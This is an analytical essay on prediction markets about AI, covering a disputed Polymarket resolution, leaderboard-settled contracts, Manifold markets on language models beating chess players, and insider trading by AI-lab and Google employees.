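In the Polymarket contract on which Hunter Guo lost $35,000, the event came before the deadline and the evidence came after it. The contract was to pay if the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May 2026. Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that owned YES contracts, reconstructed the dispute for its clients. The rules named information from the company and blockchain data as the primary source, with a consensus of credible reporting as a backup. They did not require anyone to announce the sale by the deadline.

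On 1 June Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million. YES jumped from 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought around 700,000 contracts at roughly 76 cents each. At 1 p.m. Polymarket published its note saying that later confirmation would not count, and within seconds YES cost less than a cent.

Twice, someone proposed NO and someone else disputed it. On 3 June, UMA's token holders settled on NO with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Galaxy put the trading volume at $301 million. Coin Insider had earlier reported $145.1 million for the 31 May deadline and $175.8 million for all deadlines.

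The argument for YES was that the question in the rules was whether Strategy sold, the primary source was the company, and the company reported a sale in May. Those who favoured NO replied that there was no evidence for YES at the deadline. Requiring evidence by the deadline is sensible for a contract that has to pay promptly, but it wasn't in the rules. Galaxy had a financial interest in calling the note a retroactive rule change, but the original wording supports that description. The note changed which facts counted, although Polymarket's documentation states that a clarification can't change the fundamental intent of a question.

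The lopsided vote is weak evidence that NO was right. One trader who lost money pointed out that the voters had to follow the rules as Polymarket now stated them, even if they found the outcome ridiculous. According to Galaxy, UMA's voters have never overturned one of Polymarket's clarifications.

Researchers who study these markets face the same choice of dates. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a paper on Polymarket's deadlines, dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rule, which would put Strategy's sale in June. This method suits research on what traders could have known, but it is a bad way to settle a contract about when something happened.

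Galaxy proposed that exchanges label every contract as event-based or confirmation-based before trading starts. AI contracts need this label even more, because developers often disclose what they did only months later. Suppose OpenAI finishes training a model in December and mentions the date in a safety document in March. The question "Will OpenAI finish training by 31 December?" could resolve either way. Adding "according to evidence published by 30 June" would make it resolve YES, but traders might have to wait six months longer for their money.

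### Markets settled by a leaderboard

A developer's silence doesn't matter if outsiders can produce the answer themselves. In 2025, Polymarket used the text leaderboard of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to settle contracts on which company had the best AI model at the end of a month. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A question about the next GPT's debut score can be settled the same way, without OpenAI publishing anything about the model's design.

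The differences at the top can be tiny. If two models' scores are *A* and *B*, the first should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

A ten-point lead means winning only 51.4% of the time, but a contract on first place can still pay out a full dollar on it. The rules must also specify which table counts, since the site can adjust its scores for the length and formatting of answers, which may change the order.

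Developers can influence the scores as well. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that LMArena let a few companies test many unreleased models privately and publish only the result they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions and each score has a standard error of six points. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about nine points too high by luck alone, which is nearly as large as the ten-point lead above.

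The effect of luck on a model's score should disappear as people cast new votes after the launch, but the effect of tuning a model to voters' taste lasts. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the data from the site's contests. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, though this doesn't explain away the experiment's results.

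LMArena's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulation of the leaderboard was flawed. They argued that any developer could submit models for private tests, so a company that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also pointed out that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. This rule prevents a developer from advertising the score of a version nobody can use, but the developer can still use the private test scores to choose which version to release.

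Meta had shown in April 2025 that the rule needed enforcing. It advertised a high LMArena score for Llama 4 Maverick, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta offered for download ranked far lower. LMArena updated its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

None of this makes the contract unfair to traders, who are betting on a leaderboard and can include Meta's or Google's skill at pleasing voters in their estimates. But it misleads readers who take a 60% price for Google as a 60% chance that Google has the most capable model.

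### One question, rewritten

Nobody outside a company can run a contest that reveals a parameter count, so a question about size needs another way to deal with a silent developer. One such question is "Will the next GPT exceed 5 trillion parameters?" Each version below assumes that the rules also define which model is the next GPT and count all its parameters, active or not. The price and speed thresholds are only examples.

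| Remedy | The rewritten question | What the price of YES measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fallback | Will OpenAI publish a count above 5 trillion by the end of 2028? If it publishes nothing, NO. | The chance that the model is that large and OpenAI discloses it |
| Cancellation | Does the next GPT have more than 5 trillion parameters? If OpenAI has published no count by the end of 2028, N/A. | The chance that the model is that large, given that OpenAI discloses its size |
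| Third-party estimate | Will the first estimate with the method of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* be above 5 trillion? | How much the model knows, expressed as a size |
| Expert panel | Will three of five named researchers judge, 90 days after release, that the count is probably above 5 trillion? | What the panel will believe |
| Public price | Will OpenAI charge more than $40 per million output tokens at launch? | OpenAI's costs and its pricing strategy |
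| Public speed | Will a named testing firm measure fewer than 50 tokens a second in the first month? | Active parameters, hardware and demand |

The first version is the easiest to settle, but its price is low whenever disclosure is unlikely, as with the abandoned training run. A second contract would make it more useful. Suppose traders pay 6 cents for "OpenAI publishes a count above 5 trillion" and 10 cents for "OpenAI publishes a count". Dividing 6 by 10 gives a 60% chance that a published count would exceed 5 trillion. But with prices this low, a one-cent error in the 6-cent price changes that estimate to 50% or 70%.

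Cancellation gives the same 60% without the division. It has the same flaw, that companies may disclose large and small models at different rates, and it also ties up traders' money in a bet that will probably be refunded. In the discussion of Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user writing about creators who disappear objected to cancelling markets merely because nobody knows the answer. He preferred to pay YES contracts a fair estimate of the probability. If that estimate were the market's final price, traders could push it up shortly before the end and profit. He suggested using the price from before people knew the creator had gone, or letting a panel choose.

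The third-party version guarantees new evidence, as long as someone runs the test. It would also be a close bet, since the same method put GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters. But the method is imprecise. If its errors are as wide for the next GPT as for Gemini 2.5 Pro and equally likely in either direction, it would have roughly a one in four chance of putting a model with three trillion parameters above five trillion, and about the same chance of putting one with eight trillion below it. The rules should fix the version of the test in advance, because a revised method could change the result even if nothing new were learned about the model.

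A panel can weigh all the evidence together, including leaks, prices, speed and several estimates. It is the only remedy here that could have made proper use of the 2023 reports on GPT-4, which were persuasive but unofficial. The danger, as with UMA's voters, is that panellists may look to the market price for guidance, so that traders end up betting on a result set by their own trades. The organisers should forbid panellists to trade and ask each for a written judgement before they see the others'. It would also be better to pay YES contracts according to the panel's average probability than by majority vote. If five experts each put the chance at 55%, a majority vote would pay a full dollar per contract instead of 55 cents.

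Contracts on price or speed can be settled without experts and leave little room for dispute, but they are the furthest from the original question of how many parameters a model has. OpenAI could halve its price to win customers from Google, or serve the same model faster on new chips, without changing the number of parameters. But many people who ask about a model's size really want to know what it will cost to use. For them, the price contract is better than the original, even if OpenAI one day publishes the count.

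## What do the chess markets show about expected progress?

Chess markets don't depend on what a developer discloses, so they should give a clearer record of how fast people expect language models to improve. The largest is Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess*, which was created by a user called MP and has had more than 2,000 traders. A super grandmaster is a grandmaster rated at least 2700 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player, is at about 2840.

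Astral Codex Ten found this market at 34% in April 2023. The price rose to 67% by January 2025 and was down to 42% by June 2026. The fall seems odd at first, because language models got much better at chess in the meantime.

### What MP accepts as a win

The market grew quickly with vague rules, so in March 2023 MP clarified that it was meant to test whether a general intelligence could play chess without having been built for that purpose. MP promised not to bet and offered refunds to traders who felt betrayed by the new description.

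A model may write any amount of reasoning before it moves, but it may not use anything outside its own weights, such as a chess engine or a database of games. In September 2025 MP ruled that a model may run many copies of itself in parallel, each examining a different candidate move. In December MP ruled out a model that programs its own chess engine and plays with that. Both methods search through possible moves, but with copies the model still evaluates every position itself. The September ruling could matter a lot because MP sets no time limits, so a company could use as much computing power on each move as its opponent was willing to wait for.

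Blitz, rapid, classical and casual online games all count. MP ignores games that are just for fun, but an odd opening or quick, relaxed play doesn't by itself disqualify a result. The rules don't mention illegal moves, although language models often lose that way. One trader ran a 20-game match between Claude Opus 4.5 and the engine Stockfish, set to a strength of 1800, and joked that the model had succeeded by getting checkmated in two of the games rather than just making illegal moves.

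The game must also be "blind chess". In late 2024 MP explained on Manifold that neither side may see a board and that both must follow the position from written moves. A summary of MP's comments from June 2025 requires only that the players exchange moves in standard notation. Traders then argued over whether a grandmaster could use a board. One had assumed that only the language model had to play blind, and another replied that this was wrong and that the summary was bad.

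### Language model or chess engine?

MP relies on developers' labels and the media to decide what counts as a language model. After a trader objected that anyone can label a program an "LLM", MP added a requirement in January 2025 that a reputable outlet, such as The Verge, must also call it one.

A system from Princeton shows how hard this rule could be to apply. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) joined a small general-purpose language model to a neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network processes the position, and the language model learned to turn the result into a move and an explanation. The combined system, Queen, reached a rating of 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same scale.

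Queen is more than three points short of MP's threshold, because its 2697 rating is on the scale of the chess site Lichess and MP requires a classical rating of 2700. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2730 on Lichess, but most grandmasters have classical ratings below 2700. Queen's strength also seems to come almost entirely from the engine's network. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), that network rates 2987 alone, while the language model without it rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

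A stronger version of Queen would satisfy MP's ban on outside help, because the chess network is part of its weights. Queen's makers also call it a language model, but they built it to play chess, which goes against the purpose of the market. A trader had asked in MP's market about a very similar case, a chess program hidden in the layers of a language model, and another trader thought it failed the "smell test". MP would probably agree, but the rules leave the decision to judgement.

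### Two years up, eighteen months down

| Date | Price of YES | Total traded |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 34% | not given |
| December 2024 | 63% | Ṁ740,000 |
| January 2025 | 67% | Ṁ800,000 |
| July 2025 | 53% | Ṁ1.1 million |
| 23 February 2026 | 43% | Ṁ1.8 million |
| 8 March 2026 | 48% | Ṁ1.9 million |
| 10 June 2026 | 42% | Ṁ1.9 million |

The January 2025 price came just after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. AdamK, a Manifold trader, wrote that the market was starting to look like a countdown to when a leading developer applied reasoning training to chess. By July, traders there had become more doubtful. One, pietrokc, asked how the chance of beating a super grandmaster could be above 50% when the best models still made illegal moves mid-game. Another called the fall in price long overdue and thought the price should be 25% or less. The June 2026 price is from Accrue.

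Anyone who reconstructs such a history from saved web pages has to check the dates. One copy of the market's page is dated October 2025 and shows 61%, but that price must be from around December 2024, so it isn't evidence of a sharp recovery after July 2025. The page shows total trading of only Ṁ740,000, the same total Manifold showed then, when the price was 63%. The total can't go down, and it had already reached Ṁ1.1 million by July 2025.

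### Will a grandmaster play?

MP's contract pays only if a model becomes good enough and a super grandmaster then plays it under the right conditions and loses. As with the market on an abandoned training run, the price is therefore the chance that a model becomes good enough in time (*s*) multiplied by the chance that such a game then takes place and the model wins (*g*). A price of 42% could mean *s* = 80% and *g* = 53%, or *s* = 50% and *g* = 84%.

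A trader who puts *s* at 80% is not necessarily an extreme optimist. *AI and Its Consequences* offers bets including one at 80% that a general language model will beat a super grandmaster by the end of 2028, with no mention of blind play.

The trader JohnFaben argued that *g* is low. He said blind games against chatbots are entertaining now because the chatbots make absurd moves, and he expected people to play a model on a normal board once it became a serious opponent. He thought that even if language models overtook super grandmasters, they would probably never beat one in public at blind chess. MP pointed out that Carlsen had recently played ChatGPT under exactly the conditions of the market. But Carlsen had no reason to fear losing that game, so it is weak evidence of what he would agree to against a model rated 2600. Another trader worried that a grandmaster streaming the game might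 put up a board for the audience and no longer be playing blind if he could see it.

One argument for a higher *g* is that the model needs only one win and doesn't have to be the stronger player. The difference between two Elo ratings gives the expected score, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 2400 has an expected score of 15% against one rated 2700, mostly from draws. One trader put the chance of an outright win at 4%. At that rate, models of that strength would have an even chance of winning at least one of 17 games, since 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50. Playing blind would also weaken the grandmaster. ChinmayTheMathGuy, from the discussion of GPT-5's size, guessed that it would lower his rating by 200 points, which would raise the 2400 player's expected score to 36%. A popular series of online games could therefore settle the market well before any model plays at a 2700 level.

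Another Manifold user created a duplicate market with the same title and deadline, which should help to separate skill from format. Under the rules on Manifold, the grandmaster may use a board, as long as he is trying to win. The model may use a scratchpad and copies of itself, and the creator leaned towards letting software restrict it to legal moves. But the rules exclude any hybrid model containing a specialised chess network that isn't itself a language model, which rules out Queen.

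The duplicate stood at 62% in August 2025, according to Manifold. A copy of the page saved in October shows 55%, but that price is probably older, because the copy lists 69 traders, four fewer than in August. MP's market was at 53% in July. If these prices were fair, traders expected a blind win in 85% to 96% of cases with a win under the looser rules (53/62 and 53/55). That is hard to reconcile with JohnFaben's argument. More likely, nobody had bothered to bring the two prices into line, because people had traded only Ṁ12,000 in the duplicate, about 1% of the total in MP's market.

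### A club player against every new model

In Manifold's *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?*, a user called mr_mino plays the models himself, so the market doesn't depend on finding a willing grandmaster. His rating from FIDE, the international chess federation, is about 1900, which makes him a strong club player. The market has a separate contract for each model, and others for any model that a developer announces before a given year.

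He plays one rapid game against each model, with White. Before every move he gives the model the list of moves so far and a line of text describing the current position. This makes the game much easier than MP's blind chess, where the model has to remember where the pieces are. The model may think as long as it likes but may not use tools, and it loses if it attempts three illegal moves. If mr_mino considers the model's position hopeless, as bad as being a rook down without compensation, he asks a friend, and the game ends if the friend agrees. The contract on a single model pays 50% for a draw. Only general-purpose models from major developers count, so Queen couldn't take part here either.

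Unlike MP, mr_mino bets in his own market, and he bought NO as he announced several of his wins. This is less of a problem because he posts the moves of every game, so anyone can check how the model lost.

Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 all played badly from early on. GPT-5.4 gave away a pawn on move 8 and was checkmated on move 22, though mr_mino thought it had played slightly better than the other GPT-5 models. Meta's Muse Spark was the first model to lose through illegal moves. It kept trying to recapture a piece on the same square even after mr_mino told it the move was illegal. Opus 4.7 played well until it left a bishop undefended on move 15, and the friend agreed the position was lost. Mr_mino hadn't seen much improvement across the Opus 4 series.

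GPT-5.5 reached the same position as GPT-5.4 and made the same mistake on move 8. It then cleverly saved a piece that had looked lost, but it missed a chance to reach an endgame a pawn ahead, which he wasn't sure he could have held, and it lost. He thought GPT-5.5 was a small improvement and that both sides had played poorly. DeepSeek V4 put a bishop where his queen could take it on move 11. Traders had expected roughly this result, and the market price before the game was 1.4%.

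Eight straight losses are weaker evidence than they look. If all eight models had the same expected score *E* against him and there were no draws, the chance of losing every game would be (1 − *E*)⁸. That chance stays above 5% until *E* reaches 31%, which corresponds to a rating of about 1760. The moves are more informative, because a player rated 1760 doesn't often give away a bishop for nothing on move 11.

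### From a price to an Elo rating

Mr_mino has used his market to estimate how strong traders expect future models to be. If a model has the rating *R*, the same formula as for LMArena's scores gives its expected score against him:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((1900 − *R*)/400)).

Solving for *R* gives

*R* = 1900 − 400 × log₁₀((1 − *E*)/*E*).

At a price of 20%, the fraction is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and its logarithm is about 0.602, so the rating is 1900 − 241 = 1659. A price of 50% gives 1900, his own rating.

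He published a set of these conversions before the end of 2025. The table compares them with the prices of April 2026.

| Any model announced before | Earlier price | Rating | Price in April 2026 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 1900 | 21% | 1670 |
| 2028 | 69% | 2039 | 46% | 1872 |
| 2029 | 85% | 2202 | 78% | 2120 |
| 2030 | 91% | 2302 | 79% | 2130 |

Mr_mino called his ratings upper bounds because a contract on "any model" pays if at least one of many models beats him. Suppose he plays eight equally good models in the period and each has a 3% chance of winning. The chance that at least one wins is 1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22%, close to the April price for models before 2027. Ignoring draws, a 3% chance corresponds to a rating of about 1300, not 1670. A rating of 1670 would be a fair estimate of a model's strength only if traders expected that model alone to have a chance of beating him.

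Draws cause an error in the opposite direction. The Elo formula uses the expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, but since May 2025 a draw has counted for nothing in the contracts on "any model". A model that wins 20% of its games against him and draws another 20% has an expected score of 30% and a rating of about 1753. The contract's price would be 20%, which converts to a rating of 1659. So under the current rules the figures aren't strictly upper bounds. With eight or more games in a year, the first error is probably larger. The contracts on single models have neither problem, because they cover one game and pay half for a draw.

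Even there, a price hides how sure traders are. They may put GPT-6 at 20% because they expect a model that plays at 1659. They may also think that OpenAI has a one in five chance of having trained it seriously on chess, in which case it would crush him, and that otherwise it will be hopeless. The formula gives 1659 in both cases, although in the second nobody expects a model of that strength. (Prices for distant years also include the usual discount for locked-up mana.)

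### What the tests found

The usual way to rate a model is to play it against engines of known strength. *LLM CHESS* (2025) describes the calculation. Let *Sᵢ* be the model's result in game *i* (1, ½ or 0) and *Eᵢ*(*R*) the score that a player rated *R* should expect against that opponent. The model's rating is the *R* that solves

Σ (*Sᵢ* − *Eᵢ*(*R*)) = 0,

so that its total expected score equals the score it actually made. A model that loses every game has no such rating, because any finite *R* predicts a score above zero. This is why mr_mino's games can't produce a rating.

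In November 2026, the leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among language models, at 2243 (about 2130 FIDE). GPT-6 Astra was at 1996 (about 1760 FIDE) and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1783 (about 1520 FIDE). In April, traders in mr_mino's markets had priced Gemini 4 at 27% against him and GPT-6 at 20%, which convert to FIDE ratings of 1727 and 1659. The leaderboard's FIDE estimates imply expected scores against him of 79% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 31% for GPT-6 Astra. If those estimates are right, traders were far too pessimistic about Google and somewhat too pessimistic about OpenAI. But Gemini 4 Carbon's rating comes from only 13 games and has a 95% range of about 400 points.

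Other tests give different results from this leaderboard, sometimes very different ones. The best model has a rating of only 1149 in *ChessBench* (2026), the chatbot Claude's summary of results from a benchmark of that name. In *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, jonathan (2026) introduced that summary by saying that language models are barely at the level of a novice.

| Model | Bhaskar and colleagues | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | *ChessBench* |
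|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2037 to 2178 | 1149 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 1225 to 1587 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 378 to 523 | 1119 |
| GPT-5.4 | not given | 1148 | 1029 |

(The ranges cover different settings for how long the model thinks.) The results differ partly because the tests use different scales, but that can't explain why GPT-5.5 is better than GPT-5.4 in one test and more than 600 points worse in another. Mr_mino, who played both, thought GPT-5.5 was slightly better. How a tester presents the position, limits thinking time and penalizes illegal moves evidently affects the results as much as a new generation of the model does.

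*Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, is a narrower test. It consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. The model gets a text description of the position and has to name that move. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles. Two of them, rated 2400 and 2035, each solved 75%, while a player rated 2265 solved 50% and one rated 1700 solved 47%. With 20 puzzles per person, luck can easily shift a score by ten percentage points, so the results give only a rough idea of how a puzzle score translates into playing strength.

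A trader in MP's market used this test to argue that the price was too high. He expected models to solve nearly all the puzzles by late 2027, but thought a good club player could do the same. Epoch's human results suggest that it would take a stronger player, because its 2400-rated player missed a quarter of them. The trader's other argument is more convincing. A puzzle fully describes one position, whereas in MP's market the model has to keep track of a whole game against an opponent who will look for its weaknesses.

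### Illegal moves

Keeping track of the game used to be the main obstacle for AI models. The leaderboard lists the share of moves that were legal at the first attempt, which was 86.9% for GPT-4 and 99.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This difference compounds over a game. If errors are independent, GPT-4 would get through 40 moves without an illegal attempt in 0.4% of games, and GPT-6 Astra in 82%.

Some moves recorded as illegal are mistakes in notation. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers weren't valid chess notation, compared with 0.07% for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. A human opponent would probably ask Claude to repeat a garbled move, but a testing program counts it as an error.

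The *ChessBench* summary attributes language models' weak play to failing to track the board accurately. Its most striking evidence is that a Claude Opus model went from 8% to 73% legal moves when given a list of the legal ones. But every Claude Opus model on the other leaderboard made legal moves at least 85% of the time, so the 8% probably reflects something unusual about the test. The summary's own rankings don't fit its explanation either, since other weaknesses decide a model's games once it rarely makes illegal moves. GPT-5.4 ranked first for legal play but fourth by rating, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first by rating and third for legal play.

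### Why chess lagged behind

Language models still played chess poorly at the tournament that the data-science site Kaggle held for them in August 2025. One trader put all the competitors at a level of about 500. ChinmayTheMathGuy noted that developers have typically needed one to three years to master a new test of mathematics, science or programming. Chess seemed likely to follow the same pattern, since its rules are simple and the internet is full of recorded games.

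The kind of neural network behind language models can learn to play strong chess, so the architecture isn't the obstacle. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model trained on chess reached a rating of about 2630 and won or drew more than half its games against a version of Stockfish rated around 2500. AdamK had made a similar argument in 2024, pointing to a chess network with 270 million parameters that reached roughly grandmaster strength after training on some ten billion tokens. He calculated that a developer could include enough chess by devoting 0.01% of a large model's training text to it. Another trader replied that "grandmaster-level" was a generous description of that network, and that a model playing without search might never reach the level MP's market requires.

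So developers could probably have built a strong chess player earlier, but had little reason to. Customers pay for programming and office work, and anyone who wants a chess engine can use Stockfish for free. Epoch says chess has low broader significance.

Training a model to be a helpful chatbot may also have made it worse at chess. On the November leaderboard, a version of GPT-3.5 that only continues text is rated 1643, while the chat version is rated −500 and GPT-4 is rated 6. A list of moves resembles the start of a recorded game, and the first model continues it in the same style. Several of MP's traders attributed the gap to the chat training, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what else differed between the two versions.

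Reasoning has since made up for much of this. Claude Opus 4.5 rates 175 on the leaderboard when it answers at once and 1010 when it reasons first, and GPT-5 goes from 220 to 1085. The improvement depends on the developer, and traders didn't always notice who was ahead. In April 2026, traders in mr_mino's market gave Anthropic and Google each a 73% chance of beating him before 2030, although Google's models were well ahead of Anthropic's on the leaderboard.

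The Kaggle tournament had already shown how badly a small market can misjudge this. A market with 13 traders gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an 81% chance of winning. Antena 3's *Elon Musk s-a certat, pe rețeaua X, cu un site online* (2026) recalls that OpenAI's o3 won instead, beating Grok 4 in the final. The leaderboard now rates o3 at 1334 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 345, a gap so large that Gemini would hardly ever beat o3. A few test games before the tournament might have revealed this, but traders had little incentive to run them because they could win only a small amount of play money.

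### Was the fall to 42% a correct update?

Part of the fall would have happened without bad news, because a contract with a fixed deadline loses value as time passes without a win. If traders in January 2025 saw the same chance of a qualifying win in every month until the end of 2028, the probability would have dropped from 67% to about 51% by June 2026 with no new information. That assumption exaggerates the effect, because traders expected models to improve and must have placed most of the probability near the deadline. Still, traders' opinions changed by less than 25 points.

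The price of 67% was probably too high to begin with. To justify it, even someone certain that language models would be good enough by 2028 would have had to believe there was a 67% chance of a super grandmaster losing to one at blind chess. Traders then had good reason to sell when they saw the models that came out over the following year. On the leaderboard, o3, whose announcement had made them hopeful, ranks below a chess program that imitates human beginners.

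Their methods of forecasting were no better than the data. In autumn 2025 a participant extended the trend on one leaderboard and concluded on Manifold that language models would reach superhuman strength only in 2040. Someone else took another leaderboard, with a 600-point gain in less than a year, and got the level of a super grandmaster in 2028. The first leaderboard computed a model's starting rating from how closely its moves agreed with Stockfish's:

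400 + 200 × (2^((accuracy − 30)/20) − 1).

The formula capped accuracy at 90%, so no model could start with a rating above 1800. DanielJohnston, a National Master, knew of no evidence that the formula matched human ratings and thought it overstated the models' strength by many hundreds of points.

The better data from 2026 don't settle the matter, because the projection depends on the starting point. The leaderboard's FIDE estimates for Google's best model rose from about 1735 in November 2025 to 2040 with the February 2026 release and 2130 in November 2026. A straight line from the first estimate to the last reaches 2700 in spring 2028, in time for MP's deadline, but a line that starts in February doesn't reach it until 2031. On the slower line, models would reach 2400, where an upset becomes possible, around the end of 2028.

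These results make it hard to read the 42% price as a forecast that models will stay weak. Mr_mino's prices also suggest that traders postponed their expectations rather than abandoning them. By April 2026 traders had cut the chance that he would lose to a model announced before 2027 from 50% to 21%, but had cut the chance for models announced before 2029 only from 85% to 78%. The decline in both markets was a reasonable response to the disappointing models of 2025. A further drop from 48% to 42% between March and June 2026 is harder to explain by the models' play, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was already out and was far stronger than its predecessors.

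The two markets still don't fit together well. A 78% chance of beating a 1900 player and a 42% chance of beating a super grandmaster, each by about the end of 2028, imply that if the first happens, the second has about a 54% chance (42/78) of happening too. Yet the second opponent is rated 800 points higher, and that game has to be blind and public. The 42% would make sense if traders expected a sudden jump in chess ability, perhaps because a developer decides to train for it, but it was too high if they expected the gradual improvement that the leaderboard shows.

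## What happens when people inside the laboratories trade?

Anyone can test a model's chess strength before betting on it, but a launch date is harder to check from outside. Many of the developer's employees know the planned date, and some of them seem to bet on it. The first accounts of this come from play-money markets. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* reports that its writer, a Manifold employee, met someone at each of two social gatherings in early 2023 who claimed to be trading the GPT-4 markets on inside information. One of them lost everything on a date that OpenAI allegedly missed because of delays.

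That trader may have been telling the truth about having inside knowledge. An employee who knows the planned date still has to guess whether the company will keep to it.

The accounts were anonymous, so the employee could only suspect that such people had made February's large YES bets. The review also notes that those bets were clumsy. If 1,000 contracts are on offer at each of 34, 38 and 45 cents, buying all 3,000 at once costs $1,170. A patient insider would offer to buy at 35 cents and wait. If enough sellers accepted, the 3,000 contracts would cost $1,050 and the price would hardly move. So whether the price jumps is only weak evidence of whether an insider is trading.

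### Bets on OpenAI's launches

The evidence from real-money markets is better, though most of it is still circumstantial. In December 2025 The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Their owners could have made this modest sum by guessing well.

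In February 2026 WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for insider trading on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the article at length. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, had told staff that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades. The company investigated before dismissing the employee, but no court has examined the evidence.

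WIRED also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can see which wallet (an account identified by a string of characters instead of a name) was used to buy what and when. Unusual Whales searched the bets on OpenAI events since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades. The bets were on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's browser, and on Sam Altman's job. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never traded from that wallet again.

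The company looks at the age of an account, its trading history and the size of the bet, among other things. An employee with one piece of inside information would plausibly open a new account, bet a lot and then stop trading. Someone who had never used Polymarket before, but had read about the launch and felt sure of it, would plausibly do the same.

Lucky guessers can easily outnumber insiders among the winners. Suppose 1,000 new wallets each make one large bet on a launch at 20 cents. Insiders own 20 of them and are right only 90% of the time, because launches slip. The other 980 are guessing and are right 20% of the time, as the price implies. That produces 18 winning insiders and 196 lucky guessers, so a search for new accounts that made one large, successful bet would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the wallets it found.

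Clusters are stronger evidence. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, or about $23,800 each. If 13 strangers had each guessed independently at 20 cents, the chance of all of them being right would be less than one in a billion. But the bets may not have been independent, since one person can own several wallets and several people can read the same rumour. WIRED's account of the analysis also doesn't include how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome during those hours. Matt Saincome, the head of Unusual Whales, said the pattern raises a question about whether the secret was getting out.

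Others run similar searches. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, describes a system from the company Compound AI that found accounts "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates", at least one of which traded nothing else. He also reports that about 85% of the trades flagged by another service, Polysights, won. That win rate is hard to interpret without the prices, because contracts bought at 85 cents should win 85% of the time even if the buyers have no inside information.

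### The Google engineer

One case involving an AI developer has reached a criminal court, although the bets in the charges were about search results. On 27 May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, one count each, against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. Its press release, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, describes everything in the complaint as only an allegation.

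Google publishes a "Year in Search" list of the people its users looked up most. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo read the 2025 results early, in an internal tool with a banner marked "Google Confidential", and bet on them under the name AlphaRaccoon. He allegedly risked $2,754,092 on about 25 outcomes between 15 October and 4 December 2025 and made a profit of about $1.2 million.

*Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the complaint's details of four bets, which account for 81% of the money. The last column is calculated from the other two.

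| NO contracts on … | Stake | Average price | Profit if the bet wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori being the most searched person | $937,688 | 85 cents | $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV being the most searched person | $613,587 | 56 cents | $482,000 |
| Donald Trump being the most searched person | $509,149 | 90 cents | $57,000 |
| Donald Trump being in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | $88,000 |

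These four bets don't fit the complaint's description of the account as betting on outcomes that the market treated as unlikely. The percentages in the complaint must be the prices of the NO contracts, because if NO on Censori had cost only 15 cents, that bet alone would have earned $5.3 million. So most of the money went on outcomes that other traders already thought more likely than not. The four bets would have produced about two thirds of the alleged profit, but a search for successful long shots would have missed them.

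The bet that got the most attention was on the singer D4vd, who came first on the list. According to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, the bet was only hundreds of dollars.

Outsiders noticed the account long before the charges. Dubach credits an engineer named Haeju Jeong with flagging it first, and Compound AI's system later found it again even though its owner had changed the username. The public version of the story gave a roughly accurate profit of $1.15 million but described it as made in under 24 hours, whereas the complaint describes seven weeks of trading.

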